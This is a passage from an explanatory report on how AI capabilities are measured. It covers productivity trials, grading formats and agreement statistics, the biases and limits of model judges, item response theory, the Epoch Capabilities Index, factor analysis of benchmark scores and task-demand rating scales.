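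Successes are also easier to remember. Suppose AI saves a programmer 40 minutes on each of two tasks but adds 15 minutes to each of eight others. The programmer has lost 40 minutes overall but may mostly remember the two tasks that went faster. METR's trial didn't test people's memories, so this is only a plausible explanation of the gap it found.

A related reason is that the impressive part of a job often comes first. In a METR pilot, an AI agent attempted tasks from two of the projects in the 2025 trial. The agent often got the main function working, but METR estimated that its submissions needed an average of 42 more minutes of work before a project could use them. A developer who sees working code after five minutes may feel that the job is nearly finished.

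People can form an impression of AI without seeing some of its failures. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of programmers' work at 718 companies. AI made the programmers more productive at coding, but the companies' output rose by less. When programmers used AI agents, their colleagues took longer to review the code, left more comments and sent more of it back. The programmer notices the faster coding but may not notice the extra reviewing, because somebody else does much of it. Similarly, a user who never checks a confident answer may not find out that it is wrong.

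People also assume that skills which go together in humans go together in models. The arithmetic in the *Sparks* paper is one example of this problem, and the same problem arose for test scores with the doctor's licensing exam. The assumption may distort impressions more than scores, because observers choose which skills to try and seldom test those that seem too easy.

### Experts have underrated AI too

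In March 2026, Terence Tao and OpenAI's Mark Chen underestimated how soon AI would do frontier mathematics. Neither deep knowledge of mathematics nor access to unreleased models made them reliable forecasters of AI.

Experts can also underestimate AI because of evidence they haven't seen. Most can't try a laboratory's strongest models, and many try a model only once. If a model can solve one in ten problems of some kind, an expert who gives it a single problem has a 90% chance of seeing it fail. The expert can easily blame AI in general for a failure that may be due to the particular model, the prompt or the lack of tools. Frieder and Hart's single tries at the algebra problem showed that the models were unreliable, but not that they couldn't solve it.

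METR believes that AI tools have improved since its 2025 trial and that its second trial underestimated the speed-up, so an expert who knows about the 2025 trial would be wrong to discount every report of a speed-up.

### What experts see that tests miss

In METR's pilot with an AI agent, documentation was poor in 89% of the submissions that failed the automatic tests and 75% of those that passed. Formatting was poor in 73% and 75%, respectively. These figures are rough because there were only 15 submissions, but passing the tests seems to have been almost no guide to documentation or formatting, so someone had to read the code to assess them.

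Experts are most valuable when something goes wrong that nobody thought to include in a rubric. A rubric could have covered documentation and formatting, because reviewers know to look for them. Epoch AI would not have caught GPT-6 Astra's badly chosen token limit with a rubric written in advance, but a researcher who reads the model's report can see the problem quickly.

How far expert judgements can be trusted depends heavily on how they are collected. The maintainers in METR's study judged code they would have to maintain, without knowing which patches came from AI. For future productivity surveys, METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity instead of the workers, because their answers may be less biased.

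Even the outcome in Si and colleagues' study was based on expert opinion, since no program can decide whether a research paper is exciting. Four or five people judged each project without knowing who had the idea, and they spent an average of 52 minutes on each review. They came from much the same population as the reviewers who had preferred the AI's proposals, but they could see the experimental results.

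## Can people or models grade open-ended work reliably?

Si and colleagues' reviewers scored each finished research project from 1 to 10. Other evaluators mark work against a rubric, ask which of two pieces is better, or ask only whether a client would accept it. Each format loses some information about the work, and graders can disagree when using any of them.

### What each format loses

A manager who receives ten plans for the questionnaire pilot could give each one an overall mark out of 100. This is quick, and she can take account of anything she notices. But a mark of 62 doesn't show what is wrong with a plan, and a colleague who cares less about sample size might give the same plan 75 without either of them making a mistake.

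A rubric shows how an answer earned its score, but it covers only what its writer thought of. In *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model inserted one serious error into each medical answer and left the rest unchanged. A model then graded both versions against the same rubric and often gave them the same score. In one example, an answer that recommended a hundred times the safe dose scored about as well as the original.

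Graders caught more errors when the rubric named specific facts to check. In a separate test, which paired correct answers with incorrect ones, removing those criteria raised the share of the hardest pairs in which both answers got the same score from 3.6% to 39%. A rubric for a pilot study can't list such facts, because nobody knows the result yet.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) tested rubrics on open research problems. Scientists wrote the rubrics before seeing any AI-generated papers, but they covered more than 90% of the major weaknesses that experts later found. The criticisms the rubrics missed were mostly matters of judgement, such as a complaint that a paper didn't tell a story. A rubric can therefore check whether a paper meets the necessary conditions, but an expert still has to judge its scientific merit.

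It also matters who writes the rubric. In *RubricBench* (2026), two human graders picked the better of two answers 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by a model, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a pairwise comparison, graders judge which of two pieces of work is better, so they don't have to agree on what 62 out of 100 means. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, used this format, and each comparison took experts over an hour on average. Pairwise comparisons don't show how good either piece is in absolute terms, and the better of two pilot plans may still be useless. It is also hard to hide who produced the work. The experts saw no names, but Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

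Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index, the test built from freelance projects, decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work. A real client makes a similar decision, but a pass-or-fail judgment counts an almost finished floor plan and an empty file as equal failures. The best agent passed only 2.5% of projects, so the pass rates barely distinguished the agents. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare the agents' work in pairs, and newer models generally did better.

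### Correcting agreement for chance

Two graders can agree often just because they both accept most of the work, or both reject most of it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader accepts an item.

Suppose two graders each accept 80 of 100 reports and give the same verdict on 80. By chance, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the reports and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement (pₑ) is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375, which means that 80% agreement is little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The version of kappa in Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks would give 0.60 here, because it assumes that chance agreement is always 50% when there are two possible verdicts.

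Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is hard to interpret when graders reject nearly everything. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, which would give a kappa of about 0.04 if each accepted 3% of the projects, but about 0.27 if each accepted 4%. Their pairwise comparisons are easier to interpret. They chose between two agents or a tie and agreed 56.9% of the time. Random choices would agree 33% of the time, so kappa is about 0.36. The evaluators picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were about whether to call a tie.

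In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) points out that Cohen's kappa is only suitable when the same two graders sort every item into categories. Evaluators with larger or changing panels need other statistics, such as Krippendorff's alpha. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 of them reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of problems, so the share may differ in the field as a whole.

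### How unreliable grades hide a real relation

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences and not error. Low reliability makes two measures look less related than they are. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how to correct for this:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

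Suppose a company compares models' benchmark scores with experts' grades for their pilot plans and finds a correlation of 0.50. If the grades have a reliability of 0.64 and the benchmark scores 0.81, the estimated correlation between the true scores is 0.50 / √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.50 / 0.72, or about 0.69. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to the plans' quality than it first appeared. Unreliable reviewing may also partly explain why scores for research ideas predicted the finished projects' scores so poorly in Si and colleagues' study.

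The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the benchmark and the experts both give long answers higher scores, this shared bias raises the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further. The correction also doesn't make any individual grade more accurate, so the company may know that the true relation is strong and still be unable to tell which of two plans is better.

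### When experts disagree for good reasons

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric and instructions to rate 360 AI responses to invented users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and ADHD. Their inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on what they were rating, well below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum.

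The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous, and least about ADHD. Their average ratings on a five-point scale differed by as much as 1.69 points. In interviews, each explained a coherent approach. One put safety first, one wanted to keep the person engaged, and one paid particular attention to culture.

More graders would not solve this problem. Averaging many ratings cancels out most random mistakes, but it does not resolve a disagreement between cautious and permissive psychiatrists. Their average may be a rating that neither would endorse, and it will shift if the next panel has a larger share of cautious psychiatrists. An evaluator who reports only the average hides a disagreement that developers and users may need to know about.

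### How a model judge works

A model judge receives a request and the work done in response, then marks the work or chooses between two pieces. Its instructions may include a rubric or a correct solution. Model judges are fast and cheap. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which strong model judges agreed with people's preferences about chatbot answers more than 80% of the time.

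On simple questions, model judges can be nearly as reliable as people. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used a model judge to decide whether a model had mainly tried to solve a maths problem or had concluded that it was unsolvable. The judge agreed with each of two human graders at a kappa of 0.94, and the graders agreed with each other at 0.96.

Zheng and colleagues also found that judges sometimes prefer an answer because of its position. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this can make a difference of 10 to 15 percentage points. The usual remedy is to ask the judge again with the order reversed and record a tie if the verdict changes. This removes the advantage, but a judge with a strong position bias will produce mostly ties.

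Many model judges also prefer longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges did, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones, so a length correction made for one judge could make another's grading worse. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), elaborate formatting and fake references sway both model and human judges.

A judge may also favour its own writing. This is hard to prove because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, the judge's own text may be better. Researchers need some other measure of quality to tell bias from a correct verdict.

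Judges that are unreliable on single answers can still rank models well. *WHBench* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label answers about women's health as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The two judges gave the same label to only 51.6% of answers (kappa 0.238), but their rankings of the models correlated at 0.916, presumably because many of the disagreements cancelled out over a large number of answers. Someone could therefore use either judge to choose a model, but not to check a single answer for a patient.

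### Marking physics answers, essays and plots

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human markers at Durham University. The models marked 1,922 answers to structured questions, 55 scripts of five short essays each, and 1,400 scientific plots. Older AI models wrote all the answers to the structured questions, so real students' answers might be harder to mark.

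Yeadon and colleagues measured the size of the models' errors and the rank correlation, which shows how closely the models' ranking of the work matched the human markers'. If five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, a marker who awards those marks in reverse order gets the average and the spread right, but the rank correlation is −1.

| Work | What the models had besides the work | Rank correlation with human marks |
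|---|---|---|
| University exam answers | The question | 0.70 |
| School and textbook answers | The question | 0.85 |
| School and textbook answers | A correct solution | 0.89 |
| School and textbook answers | A false solution | 0.77 |
| Essays | No marking guidance | 0.09 |
| Essays | Marking guidance | −0.04 |
| Essays | Marking guidance and five marked scripts | 0.03 |
| Plots | A scoring scale and the student's notebook | 0.84 to 0.91 |

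The figures for answers and essays come from averaging the five models' marks. The last row gives the range for the three models that could read images.

Giving the models a correct solution reduced their average error in grading school and textbook answers from 13% of the available marks to 8%, but giving them a false one raised it to 32%. On five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer because it didn't match the false solution. A judge with a faulty answer key may therefore mark correct answers wrong.

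Showing the five models a correct solution reduced the number of wrong answers they all gave full marks from 13 to 2, but increased the number of right answers they all gave zero from 9 to 12. They rejected 9.361 yards because the textbook gave 9.4, and they rejected reasonable estimates of how many books would fit in a library. A reference solution helps a judge less on open-ended tasks, which have many right answers, than on tasks with only one.

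The models gave the essays an average mark of 52, compared with 66 from people. After seeing five scripts with their human marks as examples of each level, the models raised their average to 64. Their error fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, less than the 6.8 marks by which two human markers typically differed. But the models still couldn't rank the essays in the same order as the human markers. By a rough calculation, someone who gave every script a 66 without reading it would have been wrong by only two or three marks.

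The human markers didn't agree on the order either. The average correlation between two of them was 0.054. Averaging the marks of *n* markers improves reliability according to

reliability of the average = *n*r / (1 + (*n* − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between two markers. For five markers this gives about 0.22. By Spearman's formula, even a perfect judge would then be expected to correlate with their average at only about √0.22, or 0.47. The study therefore can't show how well models judge essays, because the human marks are too noisy to test them against.

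The graders could check the plots for visible features such as labelled axes, the right units and a sensible scale. A plan for a questionnaire pilot has a few features like that, including a budget and a sample size. But graders have to judge the whole plan, as they would an essay, to decide whether the pilot would answer the manager's question.

### Judging the newest models

The Center for AI Safety built a model judge for the Remote Labor Index to avoid paying human evaluators. The judge, an agent, opened the AI's work and the professional's work in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

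| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by 2.3. With other reasonable thresholds, the Center found factors of roughly 3 and 2.5. The judge still ranked the models about right, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Its ranking could have helped someone choose the better model, but a company using its scores to estimate how many projects it could hand over would have expected two to three times the real number.

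Matching the human acceptance rate was a weak test of the judge. If all four older models attempted all 240 projects, people accepted only about 32 pieces of work in total. A judge could accept the same number but mostly different pieces, with as many mistaken acceptances as mistaken rejections. Those errors might no longer balance when the judge graded better-looking work.

The Center's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's misleading picture of the bathroom, for example, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around. Agents are still weak at using such software, so they might accept the picture, as might a person who has never used a 3D program.

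Judging work is sometimes easier than doing it. A program can check a Hadamard matrix, and anyone can notice that a video is far too short. But easy checks catch only obvious failures. As models stop producing corrupted files and unfinished videos, a larger share of the remaining faults will be ones that only a skilled person would notice.

The critic agent that the Center added for the newer models may also have contributed to the judge's errors. If the critic missed the same faults as the judge, the agents doing the work would have fixed other faults and left the ones the judge couldn't detect. The Center doesn't report testing this.

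OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval did better. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still don't consider it a full substitute for experts. These agreement rates also don't show whether the grader's errors favour particular models, which was the problem on the Remote Labor Index.

### Do a judge's answers fit together?

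Researchers can partly test a judge without human grades. If six questions are all meant to measure how well a response handles complexity, their answers should tend to rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha measures this internal consistency, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Its simplest version uses the formula for the reliability of several markers' average grade, with questions in place of markers. Six questions whose answers correlate at 0.3 on average have an alpha of 0.72.

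*Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) checked an instrument with nine such scales. A single model, DeepSeek-Chat V3, read other models' responses and answered six questions for each scale. In an early test, alpha ranged from 0.008 for handling complexity to 0.903 for transferring knowledge between fields.

Doleh and colleagues blame the two near-zero values on formatting faults in the judge's output. After they corrected the format, both scales rose to about 0.53, still below the usual minimum of 0.70. After seven rounds of rewriting questions and testing them on new responses, all nine scales scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

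A consistent scale can still measure the wrong thing. The scale for using tools had an alpha of 0.76 in the early test, although it penalised models for not using tools that the experimenters had withheld. A judge that formed one general impression of a response and repeated it six times would also produce a high alpha. Doleh and colleagues had no human raters to compare the judge with, so their study shows that the questions were more consistent with one another after revision, but it doesn't show that the scales measure the abilities they are named after.

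### What makes grades more trustworthy

Graders need to examine the work itself. Mazeika and colleagues built a website that displays dozens of file types, so evaluators could look at a 3D model as well as a picture of it. They also excluded projects whose files the site couldn't display. An AI judge needs the same access, and it needs to be tested on whether it can use the software.

Written definitions can settle some disagreements. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two models from the same family graded the seriousness of 171 omissions from clinical notes, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.177). Of 52 omissions that one model considered less serious, the other called 37 critical. A written rubric made the grades more stable but also moved them towards "critical". WHBench recommends adding anchor examples for subjective criteria. Given the physics essay results,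 evaluators should also check whether anchors improve the ranking of the work or only move grades towards the average.

Evaluators can check how strict graders are by including unlabeled human work. METR's maintainers, for example, accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already merged. Evaluators could test a model judge the same way. If the judge accepts human work at the same rate as people do but accepts far more of the AI's work, general leniency can't explain the difference.

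Several graders are better than one when their errors differ. Averaging the five models' marks in the physics study helped only slightly, probably because the models made many of the same mistakes. Their disagreements were more useful on the school and textbook questions, where sending a human marker the 20% of answers on which the models disagreed most would have caught 59% of the total error. On the essays, choosing which answers to send by disagreement did worse than choosing at random.

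Evaluators can also measure a judge's error rates and correct for them, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of good work and 10% of bad work. If it accepts 17% of a model's projects, the true share of good projects is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. But the correction works only if the error rates stay the same, and on the Remote Labor Index they evidently changed between one generation of models and the next.

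People therefore have to recheck the judge whenever a new generation of models arrives, but they don't have to regrade everything. The Center's judge accepted about 45 of Opus 4.8's 240 projects. Three evaluators could review those 45 in about 26 combined hours, instead of 137 for all 240, and would find every project the judge wrongly accepted. They would also need to review a sample of the rejected projects, in case the judge had turned down good work.

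## Can many scores be combined into a measure of ability?

A grade depends on the task as well as the model, whether it comes from an answer key, an expert or a model judge. A model that solves 80% of a set of easy problems may be weaker than one that solves 40% of a set of hard ones. Psychologists have the same problem when they compare people who took different tests. They estimate a latent ability, which can't be observed directly but would explain the pattern of results on many items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that AI evaluation needs a similar framework.

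### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory is a family of mathematical models for separating ability from difficulty. Columbia University's *Item Response Theory* explains that it places each person somewhere on a continuum that nobody can see, using the answers that people give. The two-parameter version calculates the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

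Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance of success, P, is one half. The item's discrimination, a, controls how quickly P rises with ability.

If an item has a = 1 and b = 2, a model with an ability of 2 answers it correctly half the time, and a model with an ability of 3 about 73% of the time. If a were 3, the stronger model would answer correctly about 95% of the time, so the item would separate the two models much better. An item whose a is near zero hardly separates strong models from weak ones, perhaps because its answer key is wrong.

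The curve has the same shape as the one behind the Arena ratings, with a question in place of the opposing model. Multiple-choice questions need a third parameter for guessing. With four options, even the weakest model gets about 25% right, so the curve starts at 25%. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty then succeeds 62.5% of the time.

A program estimates the abilities and difficulties together by searching for the values that make the recorded answers most likely. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so only the differences between values are meaningful.

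When AI models have taken the same test and all its items separate stronger from weaker models equally well, as the Rasch model assumes, the number of correct answers is enough to rank them (Stanford AIMS Lab, *Models*). Item response theory is more useful when models have taken different tests.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose a laboratory replaces an old test with a harder one. Model A took only the old test, model C took only the new one, and model B took both. For simplicity, assume that all items have a discrimination of 1, that the old items all have a difficulty of 0, and that the new items are all equally hard.

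| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 4 |

B's 88% on the old test gives it an ability of 2. A model with that ability would get 27% on items with a difficulty of 3, so the new test's difficulty must be 3. C's 73% on the new test then gives it an ability of 4. C never took the old test, but the formula predicts it would score about 98%.

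This comparison depends on B. Suppose B had seen some of the old questions in training and would otherwise have scored 73%. B's ability would then be 1, the new test's difficulty 2 and C's ability 3. B's contamination has therefore raised the estimate of C's ability, even though C never saw the old test. If many models take both tests, one contaminated model matters less, but the error remains if most of them saw the old questions.

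### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but with whole benchmarks in place of single items. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models score badly on it. Epoch AI estimates capability and difficulty together. By mid-2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a series of overlapping benchmarks can track progress for much longer.

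In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Six days later Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Epoch AI had calculated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a five-point lead equals about four months of progress.

An index score of 174 can't be interpreted by itself, so Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark showing the score to expect from a model at any point on the index. Where the curve is steep, a small rise in the index brings a large rise in the benchmark score, and the benchmark soon saturates.

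Estimates of ability become less certain when a model scores near the top of a benchmark. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows this with a simplified version of the index. If a new model scores 95% on a nearly saturated benchmark, its estimated ability is 176, give or take 4. If it scores lower, on the more sensitive part of the curve, the estimate is 161.6, give or take 0.75.

Perfect scores are an extreme case of this problem. The curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability, and analysts have to replace it with a slightly lower score. For a test with a = 1 and b = 0, replacing it with 99% gives an ability of 4.6, but 99.9% gives 6.9. In late 2026 Epoch AI changed to a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it as results come in. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that this gives better-justified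 estimates of uncertainty. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) objects that the new results depend on how Epoch AI treats perfect scores.

### What one number leaves out

The index is useful for putting models in order and for judging whether progress has sped up. It is less useful to someone with a particular job in mind. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split an earlier version of the index by subject:

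| Model | Overall | Maths | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

The software manager would do better to start with Fable 5.1, although its overall score is lower. Astra's score of 166 here is three points below its November score, so it isn't safe to compare values from different versions of the index.

A single scale can't represent a model that is better than another at some tasks and worse at others. In the formula, a higher θ means a higher chance of success on every item, as long as each item's discrimination is positive. This can fail badly when models are compared with people, because most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI and close to chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models do the reverse. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore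 replaces the single ability with four.

Even the right subject score doesn't show which tasks a model will complete. An expected score of 80% on a bug-fixing benchmark doesn't identify which fifth of the bugs the model will fail to fix. The questionnaire pilot has no expected score because nobody has estimated how difficult it is. To estimate that, evaluators would have to give the job to several models and grade the results, and the manager could then get her answer from those grades without using the index.

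### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tests and looks for a small number of abilities, called factors, that could explain them. In the basic version, each model's scores follow the equation

x = Lf + e

Here x lists the model's test scores and f lists its factors. L contains the loadings, which show how strongly each factor affects each test, and e is the error specific to each test.

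Suppose there is one factor, on which a maths test has a standardised loading of 0.9 and a coding test has a loading of 0.8. The correlation between the tests should then be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A second maths test with a loading of 0.8 should also correlate with the first at 0.72. If the two maths tests correlate at 0.95 instead, they share something that the coding test lacks, and another factor is needed to explain the correlation. The high correlation between the maths tests would be convergent evidence, and their lower correlation with the coding test would be discriminant evidence.

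People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a general factor, *g*, explains this. Language models show a similar pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two earlier studies of it. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found that a general factor, which they named "artificial general ability", accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

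The name implies more than the evidence shows. A general factor means that scores rise and fall together, but it doesn't explain why. In people, the causes could include genes, schooling or health. Language models have other possible causes that researchers can measure. The most obvious is size, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, since larger models usually do better on almost everything.

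### Is the general factor only size?

Kearns tested this explanation on 4,395 open models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which stopped taking submissions in March 2025. The models ranged from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters. The tests were 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. One set asks the model to detect sarcasm, and another asks it to work out what shape a piece of code would draw.

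The average correlation between the sets was 0.64. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variation the sets shared. Size accounted for 47% of the differences between AI models on this factor. Kearns concluded that the factor is a proxy for size and that earlier researchers had mistaken it for an ability.

That conclusion seems too strong, since size explains less than half of the differences. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each set, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of the same size, those that do well on one set still tend to do well on the others, perhaps because their developers used better data or trained them for longer.

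Kearns also objected to observational scaling laws, another method that estimates abilities from benchmark scores and uses those estimates to predict new scores. The method summarises the scores with principal components, which treat all variation in the scores as real differences in ability. If a model loses points because it misreads one test's odd instructions, its estimated ability falls too. Factor analysis can assign this kind of loss to the error term.

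Kearns's own model, the structured capabilities model, combines the two approaches. In this model, size affects several abilities, the abilities affect the scores through an S-shaped curve, and each test has its own error. The clearest comparison is with a factor model that has the same curve but no information about size. Kearns's model did better on two measures that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. One was the Akaike information criterion, where it scored 218,743 against 222,038 (lower is better). It did slightly worse on four other measures of fit. Some improvement was to be expected, because information about size helps to predict scores.

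The dominant factor disappears in the structured model, whose two largest factors explain 41% and 36% of the common variation. The factor model with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. Replacing the straight line with a curve therefore seems to have broken up the general factor, and adding size made little difference. Kearns instead takes its disappearance as a sign that the general factor was an illusion due to size.

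Kearns then tested how well each method predicts scores on a new set of questions. He left out one set at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the left-out set to learn how scores on that set relate to those abilities, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
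| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Both methods that use other test scores did far better than size alone, so the scores contain useful information beyond size. The difference between these two methods is much less certain. The structured model had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single set, temporal sequences. Without that set, the average errors would be 0.89 and 0.99.

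Researchers also have to name the factors themselves. One of Kearns's factors appears mostly in the largest models and has its highest loadings on tasks that require keeping track of changes over several steps. "State-tracking" is a reasonable name for it, but Kearns chose that interpretation after seeing the results. He recommends that future studies specify the abilities in advance and test whether the scores fit them.

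### Rating what each task demands

All these methods estimate a model's ability by comparing it with other models, so the results can change when new models are added. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026; preprint 2025) starts with the tasks instead, rating each item on 18 scales by what solving it demands.

Eleven of the scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the item is and how much time it takes. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne secretly moved might be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Items at each level are meant to be solvable by about a tenth as many people as items one level below, but Zhou and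 colleagues haven't calibrated this rule of thumb.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 items for each scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's average agreement with them was 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models, the most accurate of which was OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they group the items by their level on that scale, leaving out any item that has a higher level on another scale. They plot the share of items the model gets right at each level and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

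The number of hard items in a test affects this estimate less than it affects an average score. Llama answered 62% of the natural science items correctly. If the testers added 500 copies of each of the hardest items, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each difficulty level would not change.

The ratings can also explain seemingly contradictory results. One small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard version of the OlymMATH benchmark. Its abilities on the three reasoning scales are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem requires no more than level 2 on any of these scales, while a typical problem from the harder test requires about level 4 and sometimes 5.

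Zhou and colleagues used the same ratings to check what the 20 benchmarks measure. A good benchmark should test the abilities it claims to measure at a wide range of levels and demand little of other abilities. None of the 20 met both of their criteria. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but it mostly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in the text.

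### Predicting success on new items

Zhou and colleagues train a separate program on a model's past results to predict whether that model will answer a new item correctly. The program receives only the item's 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess. They measure its accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

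| Items to predict | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the items. It did as well as the program that uses ratings on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. It also took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the program that uses ratings took four seconds on a laptop chip.

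Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the project, describes the result as roughly 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be a misreading of the paper, which gives GPT-4o an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. An AUROC isn't a percentage of correct predictions.

Predictions were less reliable for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are the most like today's models. In the 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues report that on new benchmarks the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They attribute this partly to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the best models. Some models had abilities above 5, which the researchers could estimate only by extending the curves beyond the hardest items.

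### Do these measures solve the validity problem?

A scale can't measure an ability that none of its items require. Kearns used only multiple-choice questions, and he warns that his results may not apply to open-ended ones. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with long answers or several valid answers so that they could grade automatically. They later dropped about another 12% of the items because two model judges disagreed or at least one gave an unclear verdict. These choices made the data cleaner but removed the tasks that most resemble the questionnaire pilot.

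The general-scales method does have the advantage that GPT-4o could rate the manager's request on all 18 scales before any model had tried it, whereas item response theory needs some results first. But GPT-4o would base its ratings on the text of the request, and much of the difficulty lies in what the manager left out. Researchers could add a scale for how much of the goal a task leaves unstated, and Zhou and colleagues invite others to extend their list. Nearly all the present items would be at level 0 on that scale, so researchers would have no curve to fit until someone had collected open-ended tasks and graded them.

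Adding a few open-ended benchmarks to a combined index wouldn't help much either. If one of 41 equally informative benchmarks were open-ended, a model that was unusually bad at open-ended work would score only slightly lower on the index. Its poor result would be treated mostly as noise, since the other 40 benchmarks would all indicate a more capable model.

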